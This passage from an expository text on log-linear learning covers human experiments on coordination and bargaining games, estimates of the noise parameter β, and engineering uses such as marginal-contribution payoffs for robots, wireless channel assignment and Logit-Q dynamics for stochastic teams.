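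The first experiment tested the rule's prediction for the group. Preferred colours alternated around the ring, so each person had two neighbours of each type. If everybody starts with their preferred colour, nobody gains by switching, so best-response play never leaves that pattern. The potential is the number of matching links plus P for each person using their preferred colour. For P = 1 it is 40 in this starting pattern and 50 if everybody chooses the same colour. For P = 3 the values are 80 and 70. Noisy play should therefore leave the starting pattern when P = 1 and keep it when P = 3. As predicted, all three groups with P = 1 soon agreed on one colour, and all three with P = 3 kept the starting pattern to the end.

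According to Hwang and colleagues, Mäs and Nax also found that most errors came from people who did relatively badly under the current convention. The log-linear rule produces the same pattern, so this finding alone is not evidence of intent. If everybody plays red and P is 1, a person who prefers red loses 5 by switching, while a person who prefers blue loses only 3. At β = 1.5, the person who prefers blue switches about 20 times as often under the log-linear rule.

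However, Mäs and Helbing show some individual deviations that look deliberate. One participant kept choosing their preferred colour although the other colour was the best response, and another repeatedly broke the group's convention. Neither pattern changed the group's outcome in the first experiment.

Lim and Neary object that in half of the treatments the payoff gap takes only six values: ±1, ±3 and ±5. The data can therefore show that mistakes become much rarer as the payoff loss from making them grows, but they are less useful for testing whether the decline is exponential.

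### When people see more than the rule assumes

The second experiment changed only the network, so that all four neighbours of each person preferred the other colour. If everybody starts with their preferred colour, nobody matches their neighbours, and everybody's best response to the last round is to switch. Nobody matches after switching either, so best-response players swap colours for ever. In a simulation of the log-linear rule with P = 1 and β = 1.5, players kept swapping for all 150 rounds.

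The participants did not keep swapping colours. All three groups with P = 1 soon agreed on a colour, and the four groups with P = 3 swapped only briefly. Someone whose neighbours change colour every round can predict the next change, whereas a player following the rule responds as if neighbours will repeat their last choice. The swapping arises only because everyone chooses at once.

Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that people simply best-respond to the last round. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, compared a network of tight cliques with a random one. In best-response simulations, the cliques helped players reach the efficient outcome, but human subjects reached it no more often on the clique network than on the random one. The simulations matched the data only after the researchers replaced best response with the rule their subjects followed.

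Frey, Corten and Buskens, in *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, found that experienced subjects coordinated on the equilibrium that paid everyone more, even though the other was risk-dominant and therefore favoured by log-linear learning. A short experiment cannot refute a prediction about the long run, but Frey and colleagues add that subjects' reactions to deviations are evidence against the idea that noise pushes groups towards the risk-dominant outcome.

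### Errors that come in runs

Lim and Neary ran their three treatments of the Language Game with 240 students in Hong Kong, in twelve sessions of 20 people and 200 rounds each. More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round. Even so, play in every session moved between the regions around different equilibria at least five times, and in one session it did so 27 times.

Errors were far from independent. Participants erred 3% to 4% of the time in the round after they played a best response, and about half of the time in the round after they erred. The log-linear rule assumes fresh noise at every revision, which would not produce such runs of errors if the payoffs stayed the same. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome. Errors also became rarer over the 200 rounds.

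Lim and Neary then estimated how the chance of an error depends on the payoff of the best response and on the payoff of the other action. Under the log-linear rule, only the difference between these payoffs matters, so the two effects should have opposite signs and the same size. Over all sessions, the chance of an error fell as the payoff of the best response rose, but it hardly depended on the payoff of the error. No session showed both effects with the predicted signs, and Lim and Neary conclude that the log-linear rule doesn't describe their subjects.

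The test is less decisive than it looks because the two payoffs are tied together in this game. When one more player chooses a, the payoff of a rises and the payoff of b falls, each by a fixed amount. Within one group, the two payoffs therefore always change in the same ratio as long as the best response stays the same. Separating their effects requires comparing the two groups, or comparing rounds with different best responses, and errors may differ between those for other reasons. Hwang and colleagues, who include both Lim and Neary, later cite the experiment as evidence that errors depend on payoffs.

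### Asking for more

Hwang and colleagues wanted a game in which people could err in several directions. In their experiment, 100 participants played the bargaining game in five sessions. Each session had two populations of ten people and five possible agreements. Participants knew what each agreement paid them but not what it paid the other side. In each of the 200 rounds, a person had a 90% chance of being allowed to choose again in three of the sessions and a 50% chance in the other two.

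Over 90% of choices were best responses, and people erred more often when their best response paid less. Of the 1,012 errors, 844 (83%) were demands for more than the best response. Higher demands often made up most of the alternatives, so if people had picked among the alternatives at random, about 62% of errors would have been higher demands, weighting the cases by the number of errors in each.

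The difference between 83% and 62% departs from the log-linear rule. Once a convention is established, every other demand earns nothing, because nobody on the other side names it. The rule therefore makes all the alternatives equally likely, but people favoured those that would benefit them if the others followed.

Errors did not always lean toward higher demands. In one of the six main combinations of population and best response, only 41% of errors were higher demands, whereas random choice would have given 50%.

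Because errors were payoff-dependent and mostly ambitious, Hwang and colleagues think the equal split is the most likely long-run convention. The sessions were too short to test this. Three settled on the Nash solution, one on the equal split and one on the agreement that both the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and log-linear errors without intent would select. In three pilot sessions where participants could see the other side's payoffs, all groups agreed on the equal split within a few rounds, perhaps because participants already held a norm of fairness.

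### What value β takes

To estimate β, a researcher picks the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that, at this value, the total payoff of the chosen actions, calculated against the other players' previous choices, equals the total expected under the rule. With two actions, the estimation is a logistic regression of the choice on the payoff difference, without a constant term.

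Mäs and Helbing's estimate of 1.5 has a standard error of only 0.02, but β depends on the unit of payoff. They paid subjects for three randomly drawn rounds at two Swiss francs per unit, so β was 0.75 per franc at stake in a paid round.

Lim and Neary don't report a β, but we can roughly estimate it from their error rates. The table covers rounds in which a was the best response, assuming that everyone else played a.

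| Treatment and group | Loss from switching to b | Error rate | β that gives this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, group A | 0.57 | 2.3% | 6.6 |
| 1, group B | 0.33 | 20.9% | 4.0 |
| 2, group A | 0.58 | 1.4% | 7.4 |
| 2, group B | 0.29 | 18.4% | 5.1 |
| 3, group A | 0.58 | 6.5% | 4.6 |
| 3, group B | 0.20 | 34.8% | 3.2 |

Group B, which prefers b, errs much more often. The log-linear rule predicts part of this difference, because group B's members lose less by switching. But β is lower for group B in every treatment, as it would be if its members also strayed on purpose. A few other players had usually strayed too, though, which reduces everyone's loss from switching. Accounting for this raises every value of β, most where the loss is small, so it could explain some of the difference in β between the groups.

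One unit of payoff was worth HK$100, about 13 US dollars, in each of two paid rounds, so the values in the table correspond to a β of about 0.25 to 0.6 per dollar. That is somewhat below the figure from Zurich, where a franc was worth roughly a dollar. Even within one experiment, β differs by more than a factor of two between groups and treatments.

The set of games that people expect to meet also seems to affect how precisely they choose. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) assume that people perceive payoffs imprecisely and use their limited attention efficiently. People should then play differently when the range of possible payoffs is narrower, and subjects did coordinate more often when payoffs were drawn from a narrower distribution. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to noise in how people perceive payoffs. With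 a fixed β, the log-linear rule gives the same choice probabilities for a given game whatever other games a player has seen, so a β estimated in one set of games may not predict play in another.

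## Using the rule to coordinate machines

Engineers program machines to follow log-linear learning exactly, whereas economists use it to describe people and ask whether it fits. Engineers also choose the payoffs, which economists take as given. Each machine computes its payoffs to decide what to do next, and engineers aim to design them so that the potential equals the objective of the whole system. The potential maximizer is then the best outcome for the system. In a game that nobody designed, it need not be.

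### Paying for marginal contribution

Suppose two robots each choose one of two sites to watch, worth 10 and 4. A site counts only once, even if both robots watch it. Each robot's payoff could be its site's value divided by the number of robots there, or its marginal contribution, which is the amount by which the total value covered would fall if that robot were absent.

| Positions | Value covered | Payoffs, equal split | Potential, equal split | Payoffs, marginal contribution | Potential, marginal contribution |
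|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the first site | 10 | 5 and 5 | 15 | 0 and 0 | 10 |
| One at each site | 14 | 10 and 4 | 14 | 10 and 4 | 14 |
| Both at the second site | 4 | 2 and 2 | 6 | 0 and 0 | 4 |

Under the equal split, a robot that shares the first site gets 5 and would get only 4 at the second, so both stay and leave the second site unwatched. Raising β from 1 to 5 lowers the average value they cover from 11.7 to 10.05, which is less than the 10.5 they would cover by choosing at random. Under marginal contributions, a robot that shares a site gets nothing and leaves, and the robots cover 13.96 on average at β = 1.

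Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, give the short proof that this works for any objective W. Robot i's payoff is

u_i(a) = W(a) − W(a without i).

The last term doesn't depend on what i does, so it cancels when i compares two of its actions. Any change in i's payoff therefore equals the change in W, which makes W the potential.

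Using the whole of W as every robot's utility gives the same potential and choice probabilities as using each robot's marginal contribution. *Joint Cell Selection and Resource Allocation Games with Backhaul Constraints* (2025) uses a shared utility for a wireless network, but notes that players in such games may need information about all the others, which does not scale. Computing a marginal contribution often takes much less information. In the example, a robot only has to know whether another robot is at the site it is considering.

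A second machine can still add value by making the same choice as the first. Suppose two vehicles attack targets worth 10 and 4, and each attack succeeds with probability 80%. The first vehicle to choose the larger target adds 8 to the expected value destroyed. A second vehicle would add only 1.6 there, because its attack matters only if the first one fails, but it would add 3.2 at the smaller target. The vehicles therefore choose different targets.

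Using marginal contributions as the robots' utilities makes the best outcome an equilibrium but doesn't remove the bad equilibria. Suppose robot 1 can reach sites X and Y, worth 10 and 9, and robot 2 can reach X and Z, where Z is worth 1. If robot 1 is at X and robot 2 is at Z, they cover sites worth 11. Neither gains by moving alone, so best-response play can stop there, although robot 1 at Y and robot 2 at X would cover 19. Under log-linear learning, one robot has to accept a loss of 1 before the other can gain 9. At β = 1, a revising robot accepts that loss 27% of the time, and the long-run odds of covering 19 rather than 11 are about 3,000 to one.

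Hill and colleagues note that in coverage problems like these, every equilibrium under marginal contributions achieves at least half of the best possible value. Log-linear learning therefore improves on best-response play by at most a factor of two, and by less if best-response play stops at a good equilibrium.

Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, study payoffs based on the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. For a site that needs only one visitor, this gives the equal split. They write that this method often leads to games with pure equilibria of near-optimal efficiency. With an equal split, the payoffs also always add up to the total value, which matters if they are real money. As the example shows, however, the potential is then no longer the objective, and log-linear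 learning can settle on a worse outcome.

### When a machine cannot see the others

A robot cannot compute its marginal contribution if it doesn't know where the others are. Hill and colleagues study "blind" robots, which lose contact because of jamming, terrain or weather and then act as if they were alone. In the first example, each blind robot sees payoffs of 10 and 4, so at high β both go to the site worth 10. The table shows the average value the robots cover.

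| β | With communication | Both robots blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 10.0 |

Some randomness helps robots that can't communicate because it sometimes separates them, but it reduces the value they achieve when communication works. An operator who can't change β after contact is lost has to choose one β as a compromise between the two situations.

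Hill and colleagues prove that for any particular game and any margin, some β keeps the average value with communication within that margin of the best and the value that blind robots cover above zero. The second half of this guarantee is weak, because n blind robots that always choose the most valuable site they can reach already cover at least 1/n of the best possible value.

The paper's numerical example has 100 robots, one of which always watches a central site worth 1. Each of the others can go to the central site, to two sites of its own worth 0.75 and 0.25, or to one of 25 nearly worthless sites. At a β of about 9.3, the robots cover 97% of the best possible value if they can communicate. If all of them are blind, they cover about 10%, compared with 1.3% if they all crowd onto the central site. The randomness therefore loses little value when the robots can communicate, but it recovers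 only a small part of the value lost when they are blind.

They also prove that no method of choosing β works for every game. If robots have enough nearly worthless options, a low β wastes their time on those, and a high β sends them all to the same place. Either way, blind robots can cover an arbitrarily small share of the best possible value.

Changing the payoffs does not solve the problem either. According to *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025), if κ of n robots are blind, the worst equilibrium under marginal-contribution payoffs achieves max(1/(1 + κ), 1/n) of the best possible value. With ten robots, that is half if one is blind and a tenth if nine or ten are. If any robot is blind, no other payoff rule has a better worst case in these coverage games.

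### Tests on sensors, radio channels and satellites

The time bounds described earlier apply to every designed potential game, but they are usually far too large to help an engineer decide how long to run the rule. Tests on particular tasks are more useful for this.

Goto (2011) ran experiments in which sensors had to cover an area using a payoff-based rule that sometimes makes an agent return to a past action with a low payoff. The sensors ended up close to the potential maximizers even though the task had undesirable equilibria. They also adapted when the importance of different places changed during the run.

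Ali and colleagues simulated a mobile phone cell with a radius of 200 metres and five channels. Five phones communicate with the base station, and 15 devices transmit directly to receivers nearby. Devices on the same channel interfere with each other. In one version of the problem, the objective is the total data rate. A device's payoff is the total rate on its channel minus the rate the others on that channel would get without it, so the payoff accounts for the interference the device causes.

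The devices can measure this payoff during a trial under the binary rule. The base station picks a device and a trial channel at random. The chosen device transmits first on its old channel and then on the trial channel, while every device on either channel measures its own rate. This gives the rates on each channel with and without the chosen device. The base station calculates the two payoffs, chooses between the channels at random with the rule's probabilities, and sends the choice to the device as a single bit. This requires little communication, but the devices need the base station.

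Ali and colleagues compared log-linear learning with a greedy heuristic that assigns channels using exact knowledge of every link. Log-linear learning used only noisy measurements but reached the highest total rate in the simulated cell, while the heuristic settled below it. The total rate rose under both methods as the number of direct transmitters grew to about 50. Beyond that, it fell under the heuristic but kept rising under log-linear learning until it levelled off. The two methods did about equally well when transmitters had little power and caused little interference.

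This performance requires many measurements. With a single noisy measurement per payoff, the total rate fluctuated widely. Ali and colleagues derived how many measurements are enough, and for large β this number grows like β³. If the highest potential is 1, the measurement errors span a range of 0.05 and β is 100, the formula gives about 10,400 measurements of each payoff. A run of 500 rounds would need about ten million measurements.

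Some machines have too many possible actions to evaluate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Log-Linear Learning With Neighborhood Search for Equilibrium Selection*, let a revising player evaluate only a small set of actions near its current one. They prove convergence both when players revise one at a time and when they revise independently. In simulations where several satellites divided tasks among themselves, their method was much faster than earlier game-based learning methods. Like the blind-robot test, this one did not use working hardware.

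### When actions change the task

So far, the game has stayed the same in every round. Often, though, what machines do now affects what they can do later. Game theorists call this a stochastic game, or a stochastic team if all players receive the same payoff.

Suppose two robots load a conveyor belt, and each can work fast or at normal speed. The team earns 1 if both work fast, 0.7 if both work at normal speed, and 0 if their speeds differ. The belt jams for the next round with probability 90% if both work fast and 10% otherwise. While the belt is jammed, the team earns 0 whatever the robots do, and the belt works again in the next round with probability 90%. Payoffs lose 10% of their value for each round of delay, so the discount factor γ is 0.9.

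Robots that consider only the current round would both work fast. To take the future into account, they need Q-values. The Q-value of a state and an action profile is the payoff now plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

If the robots always choose the best profile, a working belt is worth 6.37 and a jammed belt 5.67. Normal speed is better in the long run, because the Q-values on a working belt are 6.37 if both robots work at normal speed, 6.17 if both work fast, and 5.67 if their speeds differ.

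At each state, the robots can treat the Q-values as the payoffs of an ordinary game and follow log-linear learning in it. But they have to learn the Q-values, which depend on how the robots will play later. If they start by assuming that future states are worth nothing, working fast seems better by 0.3, but with the correct values normal speed is better by 0.2. The game therefore changes as they learn, and its best equilibrium can change too.

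This is a problem because log-linear learning needs time to move between equilibria. Suppose both robots are still working fast when the values become correct. One must switch first, losing about 0.5 in payoff, before the other gains by following. At β = 20, this takes about 41,000 rounds with a working belt on average. If the values kept changing faster than that, play would never catch up with them.

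### Logit-Q dynamics

Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, combine log-linear learning with Q-learning, a method for estimating Q-values from experience. In each round:

1. All agents observe the new state. Each one then updates a single Q-value, that of the previous state and the action profile played there. It moves the old estimate part of the way towards the payoff just received plus γ times the estimated value of the new state.
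2. One agent, drawn at random, chooses an action by the softmax formula. It uses the Q-values of the current state as payoffs and assumes that the others will repeat what they last did in this state.
3. The other agents do repeat what they last did in this state.

In another version, each agent revises independently with a fixed probability. The agents do not need to know how actions affect the state, but they must observe the state and every agent's actions.

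Step 1 requires an estimate of the new state's value, which agents can get in two ways. They can average the state's Q-values, weighted by how often they have played each profile there, but this estimate is too low because it includes their mistakes. Alternatively, they can use the Q-value of the profile they have played most often there. In a game with a common payoff, the Gibbs distribution always gives the best profile the highest probability, so the most frequently played profile is eventually the best one for the current Q-values, even if β is low.

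Donmez and colleagues prove convergence for teams with a common payoff, provided that the agents keep returning to every state whichever fixed strategy they follow. The updates must also shrink at the right speed. If one agent revises at a time and the agents use the most frequent profile, the Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability one. If they average instead, each Q-value ends up within

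γ ln|A| / (β(1 − γ))

of the optimal one, where |A| is the number of action profiles. For the conveyor belt at β = 20, this allows an error of 0.62, but the actual error is much smaller. The Q-value of working at normal speed settles at 6.34 instead of 6.37. Independent revision adds an error that vanishes as the revision probability goes to zero.

The proof divides time into epochs of increasing length. Because the updates shrink, the Q-values hardly change within a late epoch, so play stays close to log-linear learning in a fixed game. Each epoch is long enough for play to approach the Gibbs distribution for that epoch's Q-values.

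The conditions slow learning because they require the step size to shrink faster than 1/c, where c is the number of times the agents have updated a given Q-value. The influence of early estimates therefore fades more slowly than any power of c. With the step size that Donmez and colleagues give as an example, it fades only as 1/ln c.

They tested four versions of the method on a three-state game with random payoffs, played by a team of three agents with two actions each. They set γ to 0.6 and β to 20, and ran each version ten times for a million rounds. All four came close to the optimal values, although the versions with independent revision were noisier early on. Agents that started with different Q-values gradually came to agree. For the versions that average, the theorem guarantees almost nothing here, because it allows the value of the learned strategy to be 1.04 below the optimum and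 all Q-values in the simulation lay between 0 and 1.

The simulations used a small team and did not compare the method with any other. Each agent stores a table of Q-values, one for every combination of state and action profile, which came to 24 numbers in the simulation. With 20 agents and two actions each, the table would need more than a million numbers per state. As future work, Donmez and colleagues suggest function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has fewer parameters.

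Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, keep the Q-values fixed during an episode and update them all at its end. Each episode is longer than the last, so play has time to settle before the game changes. Their guarantees are similar, and in 20 simulated runs with five states the value estimates approached the optimal ones. Unlike the later method, theirs requires all agents to agree on when episodes end and, in the version they present in detail, to know the payoffs and how actions affect the state.

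### Beyond a common payoff

Marginal contributions are less reliable as payoffs when actions change the state. In a fixed game, the subtracted term W(a without i) is harmless because agent i cannot influence it. In a stochastic game, agent i's current action can affect later states, so the agent may gain by steering the team towards states where this term is smaller because the others achieve little without it. Using the whole objective as every agent's payoff avoids this problem but requires more information.

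Donmez and colleagues cover an intermediate case, in which only one agent's actions affect the state. The other agents' payoffs can then differ from the objective, as long as the controlling agent's payoff is a potential for the game in each state. A designer can therefore give the controlling agent the whole objective as its payoff and give the others their marginal contributions.

Some machines also face opponents. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (2024) studies several competing teams. As in log-linear learning, agents respond to the latest actions of their own team and do not revise in every round. They respond to the other teams using beliefs based on all of those teams' past actions. Play provably reaches an equilibrium between the teams, even on networks where an agent's payoff depends only on its neighbours' actions.
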